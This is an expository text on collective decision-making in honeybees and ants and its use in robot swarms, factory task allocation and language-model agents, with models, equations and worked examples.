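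Scrambling the directions in a dance doesn't hinder an experienced forager returning to her own patch, since the scent and excitement that send her back remain. A colony full of experienced foragers may therefore lose little food in the short run. Grüter and Francis Ratnieks reported in 2011 that bees make more use of directions when their familiar patch stops yielding food. The loss should therefore grow as old patches run out.

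Bees that do use the directions combine them with what they already know. Foragers explore the area around the hive before they start foraging, and Wang, Mach and colleagues (2025), in *Waggle-dance-recruited honeybees expect landscape structures*, found that recruits expect to see certain landscape features on the way. Nürnberger's bees had little time to learn each new area, which may have made the directions less useful to them. Bees' use of dances also varies from place to place, according to *Beyond bee collective decision making*, which describes an analysis of how far foragers fly.

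### When sharing a location pays

A bee recruited by a dance does not necessarily reach food sooner than a bee that searches alone. Dornhaus notes that the only study to have checked this found that recruits were no faster, although they carried home larger loads. Directions can therefore help a colony by leading bees to better food, even when following them is slow.

The trade-off is simple enough to write down. Suppose that a site will last T more hours. A recruit spends w hours waiting for a dance and finding the site, then collects v units an hour. A solitary searcher spends s hours finding a site and collects u units an hour. The recruit collects more if

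v(T − w) > u(T − s)

Suppose a recruit takes 3 hours to start collecting at an advertised site (w = 3), where she gathers 3 units an hour (v = 3), while a bee searching alone takes 1 hour (s = 1) to find a site that yields 2 units an hour (u = 2). The recruit collects more only if the sites last more than 7 hours. If the solitary search also takes 3 hours, the recruit is ahead as soon as she starts collecting. If the solitary search takes 1 hour but the advertised site is only slightly better (v = 2.2), the sites must last more than 23 hours. Sharing locations therefore helps when good sites are hard to find alone, differ in value, and last long enough for recruits to reach and use them.

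*Benefits of recruitment in honey bees*, a 2006 simulation study by Dornhaus and colleagues, found that recruitment helped most when food patches were few, variable and poor, and that it could do harm when food was dense. The result for poor patches differs from that of the Arizona experiments, which found more benefit where patches held many flowers.

Researchers disagree more about how long food should last for directions to help. Sherman and Visscher suggested that directions help most when food is short-lived, while Schürch and Grüter found the opposite. Both can be partly right. When food sites change often, bees' old memories become useless and they need new information, but directing recruits to a site doesn't help if it disappears before they have made up for the time and energy they used to find it. No field experiment has yet varied how long food lasts while keeping its density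 and quality fixed.

The number of searchers may matter too. The 2006 simulation found that colony size had no significant effect, but in the field experiments of *Bigger is better* (2013), larger colonies did benefit from communication. Donaldson-Matasci and colleagues attribute this to many bees searching at once, which lets the colony find good patches sooner.

None of these experiments involved machines, so applying the condition to servers, robots or software agents is an inference. A robot with a radio receives a location almost at once, which makes w smaller than it is for bees and could make even short-lived tasks worth sharing. If the robot can detect nearly every task from where it stands, s is also close to zero, and shared locations add little unless they identify better tasks.

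Designers can run the bee experiment on their own systems by randomising only the location in each message and comparing the output with that from unaltered messages. If the agents remember locations, designers should clear their memories between runs, because what they learned in an earlier run could hide the benefit of sharing locations, as may have happened in bees.

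## Stop signals and group choice of a single option

A swarm looking for a home has to agree on one site, unlike a colony's foragers, which can collect nectar from ten flower patches at once. The swarm has only one queen, so if the bees split between two hollow trees, one group would have no queen. Roboticists call this kind of task the best-of-n problem, in which a group has to agree on the best of n options using only local information.

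Foraging dances divide recruits among several food sources, roughly in proportion to the dancing for each. That suits foragers, but a swarm choosing a nest needs some way to end the competition between sites.

### How a swarm settles on a nest

In spring, several thousand worker bees leave the hive with their mother queen and hang in a cluster nearby for a few days. Several hundred of the oldest bees act as scouts. They look for cavities, usually in trees, and judge each by features such as its volume, entrance size and height above the ground. A scout that finds a promising cavity returns to the cluster and advertises it with a dance, which lasts longer for a better site. Other scouts follow the dance, inspect the cavity and may come back to dance for it too.

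The contest ends when one site reaches a quorum, the number or share of supporters at which a group treats a choice as made. Scouts then start piping, a sound that prompts the other bees to warm up for flight.

Scouts also discourage dances for rival sites with the stop signal, a brief vibration that makes another bee less likely to go on dancing. Seeley, Visscher and colleagues (2012) studied it in *Stop Signals Provide Cross Inhibition in Collective Decision-Making by Honeybee Swarms*. The sender usually butts her head against the dancer and vibrates at about 350 cycles a second for about a fifth of a second. Biologists already knew the signal from foraging, where bees attacked at a food source use it on nestmates dancing for the same place. One signal rarely ends a dance. According to *Responsiveness to inhibitory signals changes as a function of colony size*, it causes a brief pause,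 but the effects of repeated signals add up.

Seeley and colleagues first filmed 40 dancing scouts on two swarms. Of these, 23 received a total of 109 stop signals, and they stopped dancing an average of 36 seconds after their first signal. On three more swarms, the researchers recorded 525 signals during 109 dances. The signals were concentrated near the ends of the dances, even the long ones. If signals just became more common as a dance went on, long dances should have received many by the midpoint. The timing is good evidence that the signals end dances, although the researchers only watched and did not deliver any signals.

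They then took two swarms, one at a time, to an island without natural nest cavities and offered each a choice of two identical boxes. They marked scouts with pink paint at one box and yellow at the other. Before the swarms decided, dancers received 213 stop signals from scouts with the other colour and only 24 from scouts with their own. This is cross-inhibition, a rule by which supporters of one option make supporters of another uncommitted.

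The pattern changed once piping began. Dancers then received 185 signals from scouts of the other colour and 210 from scouts of their own, roughly in line with the number of scouts of each colour. The signals were now stopping all dancing, which helps ensure that the scouts are with the swarm when it takes off.

Two further swarms had only one box to choose. Before the decision, 26% of their dancers received stop signals, compared with 66% in the swarms with two boxes. After the decision, the shares were 86% with one box and 77% with two. The difference before the decision fits the idea that scouts mainly signal to rivals. Nobody knows how a scout recognises a rival's dance. She may read the location from the dance or smell the other site on the dancer.

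### Four rates and a tipping point

A mathematical model of the swarm divides the scouts into three groups. A share x₁ supports the first site, x₂ supports the second, and u = 1 − x₁ − x₂ is uncommitted. Scouts move between the groups at four rates:

- Discovery, γ: uncommitted scouts find a site by themselves.
- Abandonment, α: supporters lose interest without any prompting.
- Recruitment, ρ: dancers win over uncommitted scouts.
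- Cross-inhibition, σ: stop signals make a rival's supporters uncommitted.

The shares then change as follows:

dx₁/dt = γ₁u − α₁x₁ + ρ₁ux₁ − σx₁x₂

dx₂/dt = γ₂u − α₂x₂ + ρ₂ux₂ − σx₁x₂

Recruitment depends on meetings between dancers and uncommitted scouts, so its term contains both shares. Cross-inhibition depends on meetings between rivals.

In *A Mechanism for Value-Sensitive Decision-Making*, Pais, Hogan and colleagues (2013) set the rates of discovery and recruitment equal to a site's value, v, and the rate of abandonment to 1/v. Scouts therefore find and advertise good sites faster and abandon them more slowly. The strength of the stop signal is the same for every site.

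Suppose both sites have the same value. Subtracting the second equation from the first gives the change in the first site's lead, x₁ − x₂:

d(x₁ − x₂)/dt = (vu − 1/v)(x₁ − x₂)

The stop signals cancel out, because meetings between rivals remove supporters from both sites at the same rate. A small lead grows only if u is greater than 1/v². Stop signals therefore break a tie indirectly, by keeping more scouts uncommitted and so raising u. The site with more dancers then recruits more of those scouts.

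The tipping point comes when u = 1/v² at an even split. Each site then has a share x = (v² − 1)/(2v²). Recruitment exactly replaces the scouts that lose interest, so discovery has to replace those lost to stop signals:

vu = σx²

Putting in the values of u and x gives the level of cross-inhibition needed to break the tie:

σ* = 4v³/(v² − 1)²

For two poor sites with v = 2, this is 32/9, or about 3.6. For two good sites with v = 5, it is 500/576, or about 0.87.

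With σ = 2, a swarm choosing between the poor sites therefore settles with about 41% of scouts supporting each and 19% uncommitted. A lead would grow only if more than 25% were uncommitted, so the tie holds. With the good sites, 4% uncommitted is enough for a lead to grow, so the tie breaks and the swarm ends up with about 84% of scouts at one site, 12% at the other and 4% uncommitted. Chance determines which site wins, as with two equal ant trails.

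Waiting makes sense when both sites are poor, because the uncommitted scouts may still find something better. In a simulation by Pais and colleagues, two equally poor sites stayed tied until scouts discovered a third, better one, which the swarm then chose. If nothing better turns up, the swarm could strengthen its stop signals over time. Once σ passed 3.6, it would settle on one of the poor sites before it ran out of the honey the bees carry. In the model, however, no amount of stop signalling breaks the tie when v is 1 or less, because u would have to exceed 1.

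The model predicts the waiting, but direct evidence from swarms is more limited. Pais and colleagues point to an experiment in which swarms chose one good site over four mediocre ones. The swarms presumably had to hold off choosing a mediocre site until scouts had found the good one.

Breaking a tie between poor sites still takes stronger signalling when the strength of stop signals varies with site quality. In *Psychophysical Laws and the Superorganism* (Reina, Bose and colleagues, 2018), scouts from better sites also inhibit their rivals more. For a site of quality v, the rate of discovery is kv, abandonment is k/v, and recruitment and cross-inhibition are both hv, so h/k measures how much scouts rely on signals compared with their own exploring. The same steps give a tipping point of h/k = (2v + 1)/v², which is 1.25 for v = 2 and 0.44 for v = 5.

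### Too much inhibition

When one site is better than the other, some cross-inhibition helps the swarm reach a quorum for it. But Pais and colleagues found that beyond a certain level, a second stable outcome appears in which most scouts support the worse site. A swarm that happens to start leaning toward the worse site may then keep supporting it. The simulations in *Psychophysical Laws and the Superorganism* show a similar trade-off. Stronger signalling made decisions faster, but the two sites had to differ more before the swarm could reliably pick the better one.

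The way bees respond to stop signals could shift this balance. In the equations, inhibition is proportional to the number of signals, so even a few have some effect. Real dancers, however, seem to stop only after several signals. *Non-linear inhibitory responses enhance performance in collective decision-making* (March-Pons, Pastor-Satorras and Miguel, 2024) therefore tests a model in which inhibition stays weak until about 30% of the swarm supports the rival site. With sites of quality 9 and 10, the simulated swarm decided sooner and left fewer bees at the losing site. It also chose the better site less often, because whichever site first reached the 30% level could suppress the other. For two sites this similar, the time saved may matter more than the lost quality.

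### From equations to robots

The equations describe shares of a whole swarm, but a robot needs rules about what to do next. *A Design Pattern for Decentralised Decision Making* (Reina, Valentini and colleagues, 2015) gives a general method for deriving rules for individual agents from the equations, so that the group behaves as the equations predict. Its guidelines cover groups of identical agents and mixed groups, and include ways to deal with agents that meet only those nearby.

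Converting these rates into probabilities for each robot is simple when every robot is equally likely to meet every other. Suppose each robot meets four others a minute, rates are per minute, and both sites have v = 2. A recruitment rate of 2 means that an uncommitted robot should adopt a supporter's site in half of its meetings with supporters. A cross-inhibition rate of 3.6 means that a committed robot should become uncommitted in 90% of its meetings with supporters of the other site. An abandonment rate of 0.5 means that a committed robot should have about a 0.8% chance of abandoning its site each second. These rules don't require a count of either site's supporters.

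Agents in a real network hear from only some of the others. Gray, Franci and colleagues (2017) modelled this case in *Multi-agent decision-making dynamics inspired by honeybees*. Each agent holds a number that is positive if the agent favours option A and negative if it favours option B. One setting controls the agents' attention to their neighbours' opinions, and another controls their resistance to forming an opinion. If neither option has an advantage, the group stays undecided until attention exceeds resistance. This holds for any fixed network in which information can travel from every agent to every other. Gray and colleagues also added a rule that gradually raises agents' attention to their neighbours until the group agrees, much like a swarm that strengthens its stop signals after a long wait.

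### Density and movement

Physical robots have to be close enough to exchange messages. *Honeybee-like collective decision making in a Kilobot swarm* (March-Pons, Múgica and colleagues, 2023) used up to 35 Kilobots, the same kind of small robot that Hunt and colleagues used to test projected marks. The robots chose between two imaginary nest sites in a round arena 40 centimetres across, and each could use messages from up to 7 centimetres away.

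The robots recruited one another but had no stop signals. A robot advertised the better site for 10 time steps or the worse one for 7, then became uncommitted. At each step, an uncommitted robot took up site j with probability

p = (1 − λ)π + λf

where π is the chance of discovering the site alone, f is the share of robots nearby that are advertising it, and λ is how much the robot relies on others. Suppose that λ = 0.6, and that the worse site is easier to find, with π = 0.4 against 0.2. If 30% of the robots nearby advertise the worse site and 50% the better one, the probabilities are 0.34 and 0.38. The advertising has just outweighed the difference in how easy the sites are to find.

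In the experiments with those values of π, the worse site usually had more supporters when λ was zero. At λ = 0.3, either site was equally likely to lead. At 0.6 and above, the most common result was a strong majority for the better site, with at least twice as many robots advertising it as the worse one.

March-Pons and colleagues then varied the number of robots, this time with sites that were equally easy to find. Very small groups failed to reach a strong majority at any of the three levels of λ tested. Agreement improved as the group grew, then levelled off at about 30 robots, close to what the equations predict for a group in which every robot can receive messages from all the others.

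Movement partly made up for having fewer neighbours within range. In simulations, 35 stationary robots needed a range of about 6.5 centimetres to form a network that linked most of them. For moving robots, a range of 3.75 centimetres, barely more than the width of a robot, was enough when all contacts over about eight seconds were counted. Moving robots also agreed more strongly than stationary ones, especially in small groups whose members relied heavily on one another.

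With 35 robots, the group covered nearly a quarter of the floor, far more than Hunt's largest swarms did. Crowding had made Hunt's marks almost useless, but it helped this group because a robot with more neighbours gets a better sample of the group's opinions.

### Direct-switch against cross-inhibition

Many robot swarms use a simpler rule than bees do, called direct-switch, in which an agent immediately copies a neighbour's opinion. Under cross-inhibition, the bees' rule, an agent that hears a conflicting opinion first becomes uncommitted, and only uncommitted agents adopt a neighbour's opinion. *Bio-inspired decision making in robot swarms under biases* (Zakir, Carletti and colleagues, 2026) compares the two rules when some of what the robots learn doesn't reflect the group's opinions.

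Zakir and colleagues considered three disturbances. Stubborn agents keep broadcasting one opinion and ignore what they hear. An attacker may intercept and alter messages, or a robot may ignore its neighbours and adopt whatever option it discovers independently. They describe all three disturbances with two numbers. The first, η, is the share of opinion updates that the disturbance affects. The second, ηₐ, is the share of the affected updates that favour the better option, A. If 10 robots in a swarm of 100 are stubborn and 3 of those 10 support A, then η = 0.1 and ηₐ = 0.3. Altering a tenth of all messages, with 30% of the altered ones supporting A, gives the same numbers.

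Let a and b be the shares of robots supporting the better and the worse option, and q and r the quality of each. Robots broadcast for longer when they support a better option. Under direct-switch,

da/dt = (1 − η)ab(q − r) + η[ηₐb − (1 − ηₐ)a]

Without disturbances, only the first term remains, and the better option gains support until all the robots agree. But the first term shrinks as agreement grows, because fewer robots are left to convert, while disturbances keep converting members of the majority. If the options are equally good, the first term is zero, and disturbances alone determine the split.

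Under cross-inhibition, with u for the uncommitted share,

da/dt = (1 − η)a(qu − rb) + η[ηₐu − (1 − ηₐ)a]

db/dt = (1 − η)b(ru − qa) + η[(1 − ηₐ)u − ηₐb]

In this version, a disturbance that conflicts with a robot's opinion only makes it uncommitted. It then receives most of its messages from the majority, so it usually rejoins them. In a stronger version, the disturbance switches the robot straight to the other option.

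Solving these equations for one case shows how far apart the rules are. Suppose that the better option has a quality of 0.52 and the worse one 0.48, that one update in ten is disturbed, and that 52% of the disturbances favour the better option. The swarm can come to rest in these states:

| Rule and outcome | Better option | Worse option | Uncommitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct-switch | 61% | 39% | none |
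| Cross-inhibition, better option wins | 89% | 1% | 10% |
| Cross-inhibition, worse option wins | 2% | 86% | 12% |

Direct-switch has only one resting state, in which the swarm leans towards the better option without a firm majority. Cross-inhibition has two, each with a firm majority, and early chance events can decide which one the swarm reaches.

### How much disturbance each rule can take

Zakir and colleagues simulated 100 Kilobots that had to agree on the more common colour on a floor of red and blue tiles. Each robot sampled tiles for an average of 100 seconds to estimate how common its chosen colour was, then broadcast that colour for a time proportional to the estimate. The estimates were very noisy because each robot crossed only a small part of the floor. A robot made an independent discovery by adopting the colour of the tile beneath it.

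Direct-switch produced a stable majority for the right colour only when disturbances were rare:

- With a 55–45 split of tiles, it did so while no more than about 10% of updates were disturbed.
- With a 52–48 split, the limit was about 5%.
- With equal numbers of tiles, even weak disturbances usually left the swarm divided.

Cross-inhibition maintained a clear majority until about 40% of updates were disturbed in the milder version and about 17% in the harsher one. These limits were the same regardless of the difference in quality between the options or the direction of the bias, but the majority did not always choose the better option.

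Disturbances that favour the worse option are a harder test. The researchers separated quality from tile colour, so the better option could be the rarer one. With 10% of updates disturbed and the worse option 92% as good as the better one, direct-switch split the swarm about evenly when about a quarter of the disturbances favoured the better option. Cross-inhibition always produced a majority, but sometimes for the worse option.

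The physical experiments used 50 Kilobots on a square metre of tiles, with 25 robots starting on each side. There were 24 trials, three for each combination of two rules, two differences in quality and two levels of bias. A trial ended when 70% of the robots had supported the same option for a minute, or after 20 minutes. The results followed the trends in the simulations, except for small differences near full agreement that probably arose because some robots got stuck at the walls.

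All 24 trials tested independent discovery in its harsher version. The case for stubborn robots and altered messages rests on the mathematics, which treats the three disturbances as equivalent when the swarm is large and well mixed. Zakir and colleagues warn that differences could matter in small swarms or ones spread over space. For example, ten stubborn robots gathered in one corner would mostly influence their neighbours there. An attacker that changed its messages as opinions shifted would also fall outside the equations, which assume a constant bias. (Stubborn robots are faulty or hostile here, and conflicting interests among agents raise further problems.)

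### Speed, accuracy and the wrong choice

Without disturbances, direct-switch usually picks the better option more reliably than cross-inhibition. With weak disturbances, it can still appear more accurate, but partly because Zakir and colleagues counted a run as correct if 75% of the swarm ever supported the better option within the time limit. A swarm that hovers around 60% support may briefly cross that threshold by chance.

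A moderate level of disturbance can make cross-inhibition more accurate. When the disturbances don't favour the worse option, raising η can remove the state in which the worse option wins and still leave the better one with a clear majority. Beyond that point, more disturbance only weakens that majority.

Larger swarms using cross-inhibition chose the worse option less often because random swings in opinion were smaller. Their decision times hardly changed between 50 and 400 robots, whereas swarms using direct-switch took longer to decide as they grew. The simulations did not model collisions, which would slow a crowded swarm under either rule.

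Both rules did worse with more options. Under direct-switch, agreement fell sharply when the number of options rose from two to three or five, even with less than 10% of updates disturbed. Cross-inhibition maintained agreement when less than 15% of updates were disturbed, but the level of disturbance that led to deadlock fell with each added option.

Which failure is worse depends on what happens after the vote. Zakir and colleagues suggest that direct-switch may suit a swarm that reports to a human operator, because the operator can see from a narrow split that the options are hard to separate. A swarm that has to choose on its own which chemical spill to contain first may do better with cross-inhibition. A firm majority in a swarm using cross-inhibition is evidence that the swarm has agreed, but not that it chose the best option.

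### When the best option keeps changing

Cross-inhibition has a different drawback for foragers. A swarm chooses a nest once, but a feeder that is best in the morning may be the worse one by noon. Bidari, Peleg and Kilpatrick (2019), in *Social inhibition maintains adaptivity and consensus of honeybees foraging in dynamic environments*, modelled a colony with two feeders, one twice as good as the other, that swapped quality at regular intervals. They compared four ways in which bees might influence each other:

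- Direct switching: bees at the better feeder convert those at the worse one.
- Discriminate stop signals: when bees from different feeders meet, one stops foraging.
- Indiscriminate stop signals: when any two foragers meet, one stops.
- Self-inhibition: when two bees from the same feeder meet, one stops.

Direct switching gave the highest yield under most conditions. Converted bees kept foraging, while a bee that received a stop signal had to find a feeder again or wait for another bee to recruit her. Self-inhibition did slightly better when the feeders swapped very often, because it kept more bees at home, so fewer wasted a trip to the worse feeder. When the feeders swapped every 100 minutes, all the methods except indiscriminate stop signals performed about equally well.

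Strong discriminate stop signals, which bees direct only at dancers for rival options, help a swarm choose a nest but could trap a foraging colony at a poor feeder. After the feeders swapped quality, the many bees at the formerly better feeder stopped the dances of the few that had found the one that was now better. Black garden ants get stuck at a poor feeder in much the same way, but because of pheromone and memory rather than inhibition.

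These results don't contradict those of Zakir and colleagues, because the tasks differed. Zakir's swarms had to agree on an option while the options stayed the same, whereas Bidari's colonies had to change their choice when the options changed. Bidari's version of direct switching also had an advantage, because it converted bees from the worse feeder to the better one. Zakir's robots copied supporters of either option and merely heard more often from supporters of the better one.

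Real foragers may not use direct switching at all. Observers have rarely seen scouts switch their dances from one nest site to another, and nobody has tested whether foragers switch more often when food changes quickly. The model also assumes that a feeder has room for every bee, and Bidari and colleagues note that crowding could change the ranking of the four methods.

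## Response thresholds compared with auctions

Trails, dances and stop signals change how strongly a colony advertises a task or a place, but they do not determine which workers respond. Biologists have found that some ants and honeybees take up a task when the need is slight, while others wait until it is pressing. A worker's response threshold is the strength of demand at which she becomes likely to take up a task. Engineers have used both thresholds and auctions to assign jobs to machines or robots, and several studies have compared the two.

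### Keen and reluctant workers

In the 1990s, Eric Bonabeau, Guy Theraulaz and Jean-Louis Deneubourg put the idea into a formula. If the demand for a task has strength s and a worker's threshold for that task is θ, she takes it up with probability

P = s² / (s² + θ²)

The response probability has the same form as the choice function for ants at a fork with k = 0 and n = 2, with the threshold in place of the rival trail. It is one-half when demand equals the threshold. At a demand of 10, the probability is 100/125, or 0.8, for a keen worker with a threshold of 5, and 100/500, or 0.2, for a reluctant worker with a threshold of 20.

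Reluctant workers act as a reserve because demand rises when work goes undone. Suppose a colony has ten keen workers and ten reluctant ones, each decides once an hour whether to spend that hour on the task, and demand stays level when ten are at work. At a demand of 10, eight keen workers and two reluctant ones respond on average, which is just enough. If five of the keen workers die, only six workers respond at first. The others don't need to know about the deaths, because they respond to demand, which then climbs to about 21. At that level ten workers are on the task again, and slightly more than half of them are reluctant ones.

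Bonabeau, Theraulaz and Deneubourg (1998) showed that fixed thresholds can account for the results of experiments on *Pheidole* ants that Edward O. Wilson published in 1984. Small *Pheidole* workers usually feed the brood and clean the nest, while large ones cut up prey and defend the colony. When Wilson removed small workers, large ones took over their jobs.

Fixed thresholds do not explain how identical workers could come to differ. In *Response threshold reinforcement and division of labour in insect societies*, Theraulaz, Bonabeau and Deneubourg therefore let thresholds change with practice. In their main simulation, a worker's threshold for a task fell by 10 for each unit of time she spent on it and rose by 1 for each unit she spent away from it. A worker therefore becomes more willing to do a task if she spends more than one-eleventh of her time on it, and less willing if she spends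 less.

Five identical workers started with a threshold of 500 for each of two tasks. Small chance differences grew until three workers specialised in the first task and two in the second. Each of the three spent about 55% of its time on its task, and each of the two spent about 80%, so both tasks got about the same amount of work. No specialists appeared when workers forgot too quickly, that is, when their thresholds rose too fast between bouts of work.

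Biologists could also use the model to design a test that separates the effect of practice from that of age. In a simulated colony of 100, Theraulaz and colleagues removed all 50 specialists in one task and later put them back. Other workers took over if the specialists were gone for more than about 1,700 time units, and kept the job after the specialists returned if the absence lasted more than about 3,700. If age alone set the thresholds, we would not expect the replacements to keep the job.

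Response thresholds probably explain only part of the division of labor in real colonies, as Ulrich (2021) concludes in *Response thresholds alone cannot explain empirical patterns of division of labor*. An engineer can still use the threshold rule, but has to test it as an algorithm.

### Trucks and paint booths

The best-known test is assigning trucks to paint booths in a factory. Each truck must be painted the colour its customer chose, and any of several booths can do it. Changing colour takes time and wastes paint, so booths should specialise, but not so strictly that trucks pile up while a booth stands idle. The web servers that lost five minutes whenever they changed applications posed a similar problem.

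An engineer named Morley solved it for General Motors with an auction. Ghizzioli, Nouyan and colleagues (2004), in *An Ant-Based Algorithm for the Dynamic Task Allocation Problem*, report that his system did 10% better than the central scheduler it replaced. Many details are secret, but a published reconstruction has each booth bid in proportion to

w(1 + Ce) / Tᴸ

where w is the truck's importance, T is the wait before painting could start, and e is 1 if the last truck in the booth's queue has the same colour and 0 if not. The highest bid wins. When Ghizzioli and colleagues tuned the constants, they got C = 7,200 and L = 2.78. With those values, a booth with the right colour outbids one with the wrong colour unless its wait is more than about 24 times as long.

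Campos and colleagues replaced this bid with a threshold rule. Each booth has a threshold for each colour, which falls when the booth wins a truck of that colour and rises when another booth wins one. Demand for a colour grows with the number of trucks waiting for it. The booth with the highest response value gets the truck, so this is still an auction, with bids set by a threshold formula.

Cicirello and Smith stayed closer to insect behavior in *Wasp-based Agents for Distributed Factory Coordination*. Their threshold formula gives the probability that a booth competes for a truck, and demand is how long the truck has waited. If several booths compete, one with less work in its queue is more likely to win. They point out that, in market terms, their booths learn when to bid.

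Ghizzioli and colleagues modified the wasp method and compared all these rules on 1,000 simulated working days. Each day had up to 24 identical booths and 2,016 trucks, usually in 12 colours. Painting a truck took 5 minutes and changing colour took 10. The trucks arrived over 420 minutes, which was just enough time for 24 booths to paint them all if no booth changed colour. The table shows the number of minutes until the last truck was finished.

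| Rule | Fastest quarter of days, at most | Median | Slowest quarter of days, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modified threshold rule | 497 | 509 | 525 |
| Morley's auction | 484 | 531.5 | 706 |
| Cicirello and Smith | 749 | 812.5 | 864 |
| Campos and colleagues | 844 | 887 | 940 |
| Least-busy booth wins | 944 | 980 | 1,017 |

The modified threshold rule had the best median, but Morley's auction did better on its good days and much worse on its bad ones. This may be because, on about half the days, the common colours became rare halfway through.

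The threshold rules differed from each other much more than the best of them differed from Morley's auction. Most of the improvement over Cicirello and Smith came from changing which truck the booths used to update their thresholds. Cicirello and Smith's booths used the truck they were painting, while the modified booths used the last truck in the queue, whose colour determines whether the next truck will require a colour change. The new rule alone cut the median from 812.5 minutes to 526. The bottom row of the table is also a kind of auction, but its bids ignored specialisation, so the content of the bids mattered more than whether the booths bid.

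In a second test, two groups of booths were each faster at painting different colours. The modified rule finished in a median of 486 minutes, against 906 for Morley's auction. The comparison favoured the modified rule, because Ghizzioli and colleagues added painting speed to the threshold formula but not to Morley's bid. Without that addition, their rule still finished in 548 minutes.

Threshold rules may also need more shared information than their insect origin suggests. Kittithreerapronchai and Anderson (2003) studied the same problem in *Do ants paint trucks better than chickens?* and found that the usual local update of thresholds did worse than a global one.

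### When accurate information is missing

Unlike the length of a factory queue, a robot's position may not be known exactly, even to the robot itself. Kalra and Martinoli (2006), in *A Comparative Study of Market-Based and Threshold-Based Task Allocation*, tested how much this uncertainty matters. They simulated robots in a square field 100 units on a side. There were always 20 events waiting, each of which might represent a broken machine or a parcel to collect, and a new one appeared whenever a robot dealt with an old one. They measured events handled, distance travelled, computing time and messages over 100 time steps, and repeated each test 100 times.

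In the auction, each free robot bid its distance to the nearest unassigned event, and the shortest distance won. A reserve price kept events from going to robots that were very far away. In the threshold method, a robot ignored any event whose stimulus, defined as 1 divided by its distance from the robot, was below the threshold.

Kalra and Martinoli found that the threshold method worked best when robots chose events without randomness, so their robots went to the nearest event within a set distance. This rule keeps little of the insects' formula. Since robots did not consult one another, two could head for the same event. If a robot came very close to a teammate, it briefly moved at random to separate them.

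With accurate information, the auction always handled more events and required less travel than the threshold method, but it relied on messages. The threshold method required none, while each robot in the auction could send one bid and receive one announcement per event. With 40 robots and 20 events, that is up to 1,600 messages in a round.

The auction lost its lead in events handled when the robots' position estimates had random errors with a standard deviation above about 8 units. Errors in the events' positions had nearly the same effect. Such errors can make the auction choose a farther robot. In a simplified case, one robot is 10 units from an event and another is 14. If their distance estimates have independent, normally distributed errors, the farther robot almost never wins the auction when the standard deviation is 1, but wins about 36% of the time when it is 8.

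Even then, the auction's robots travelled less when there were at least as many robots as events. Whether the shorter distance justifies the auction's messages depends on the relative cost of fuel and radio traffic.

*New task allocation methods for robotic swarms* also criticizes auctions for needing an auctioneer and long-range communication, though it accepts that an auction can still be the most efficient method. Kalra and Martinoli's results weaken the objection about range. With 40 robots, the auction handled as many events with a communication range of 10 to 15 units as with unlimited range, because the robots best placed to take an event are usually close to one another. This explanation would not hold for tasks that any agent can do from anywhere, such as answering queries. The simulation treated robots as points that moved perfectly, so it left out collisions.

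### What gossip can guarantee

In 2017, Su, Su and colleagues, in *Ant-Inspired Dynamic Task Allocation via Gossiping*, proved guarantees that hold in every case meeting their assumptions, not just in the cases a simulation tests. They assumed that all agents receive the current demand for every task and that, in each round, every agent exchanges a short message with another chosen at random.

One method uses the idea, taken from insects, that workers who differ can divide up work without consulting one another. The agents first run a gossip protocol until each has a different number. They then split the range of numbers into blocks, one per task, each sized in proportion to demand for that task. When demand changes, each agent works out the new blocks and goes to the task whose block contains its number.

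For example, suppose agents 0 to 99 serve three tasks that need 50, 30 and 20 agents. The blocks are 0–49, 50–79 and 80–99. If the needs change to 40, 30 and 30, the blocks become 0–39, 40–69 and 70–99. Ten agents move from the first task to the second and ten from the second to the third, for a total of 20 moves. Moving ten agents straight from the first task to the third would have been enough.

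Su and colleagues proved that this method never makes more than k − 1 times the minimum number of moves, where k is the number of tasks. After the initial gossip, it responds to new demands in a fixed number of rounds, however many agents there are. It needs some spare agents because a few numbers may go unused. An agent that misses an update finds its correct place when it next receives the demands.

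Their other methods trade these properties against one another:

- If agents also change their numbers after each shift in demand, they make only the minimum number of moves, but an agent that misses an update can upset the allocation.
- A method without spare agents also makes the minimum number of moves, but it has to gossip again after every change, for a number of rounds that grows with the square of the logarithm of the number of agents.
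- A method in which agents keep estimating their rank by comparing identity numbers can recover when some of them fail permanently. Its agents may change tasks even when demand is steady.

The guarantees hold with high probability, but only if every agent can reach every other. Robots with short-range radios would not meet that condition.

### Tasks that nobody has found

Thresholds, auctions and gossip all assume that the demand for each task is known. In *A Comparison of New Swarm Task Allocation Algorithms in Unknown Environments*, Cai, Harasha and Lynch (2022) studied agents that must find the tasks first. They simulated 100 agents on a 50 by 50 grid. The number of tasks ranged from one to 80, but together the tasks always needed 80 agents. An agent that joined a task stayed there.

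One method adapted the way ants choose a nest. Agents started at a home base, and some went exploring. An explorer that found a task either joined it or went home to recruit others, and it was more likely to join at once if the task had few places left. Unlike a colony choosing a nest, the agents had to divide themselves among all the tasks.

The other method used virtual pheromone. A simple device on each of the 2,500 squares relayed information about tasks to neighbouring devices, up to 25 squares from each task. An agent chose among the tasks it learned of with probability proportional to the number of places left divided by the square of the distance. It was therefore equally likely to choose a task 10 squares away with four places left or one 5 squares away with a single place left.

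Cai and colleagues compared the nest-choice method and virtual pheromone with a Lévy walk, a random search that mixes many short moves with a few long ones. The nest-choice method finished about 100 rounds sooner than random search with six tasks or fewer, was about equal with seven to ten, and was slower with more. Virtual pheromone was faster than random search with up to 25 tasks, about equal with 30 to 60, and slower with 70 or 80. With that many tasks, agents received so much information that it no longer guided them well, much as Hunt's robots got little guidance from a floor covered in marks.

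Random search needed no messages. The nest-choice agents sent fewer than 1.2 messages each per round, or at most about 120 for the whole group. Each pheromone device sent fewer than 1.3, but with 2,500 devices the total could reach about 3,250. Virtual pheromone therefore needed many devices and messages to achieve its speed, which would be easier to justify where the devices were already in place.

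### Language-model agents

Developers now face the same allocation problem with language-model agents, which may differ in skill and have long queues of work. Some recent systems let agents bid a price for each task. In *DEALS* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), each agent instead compares queues and past success with its neighbours.

For a given type of task, agent i scores a transfer to agent j as

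R = Bᵢ − Bⱼ + V(qⱼ − qᵢ)

B is the number of tasks an agent has waiting or in progress, q is its estimated success rate, and V sets the weight of skill against workload. An agent forwards a task to its highest-scoring neighbour if that score is above 1. Suppose an agent has 6 tasks and a success rate of 0.4, while its neighbour has 10 tasks and a success rate of 0.8. The score is −4 when V = 0, so the task stays, but it rises to 4 when V = 20, so the task moves. Calculating the score requires no extra call to a language model.

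The success rates in DEALS come from a warm-up period with checked answers, so an agent can raise its rate only by succeeding. This makes the rates safer than thresholds that fall with practice, as in the model of Theraulaz and colleagues, where a worker becomes more likely to take on a task each time she does it, even if she does it badly. However, Huang and colleagues froze the rates before testing, so the agents could not adjust if their skills or the tasks changed.

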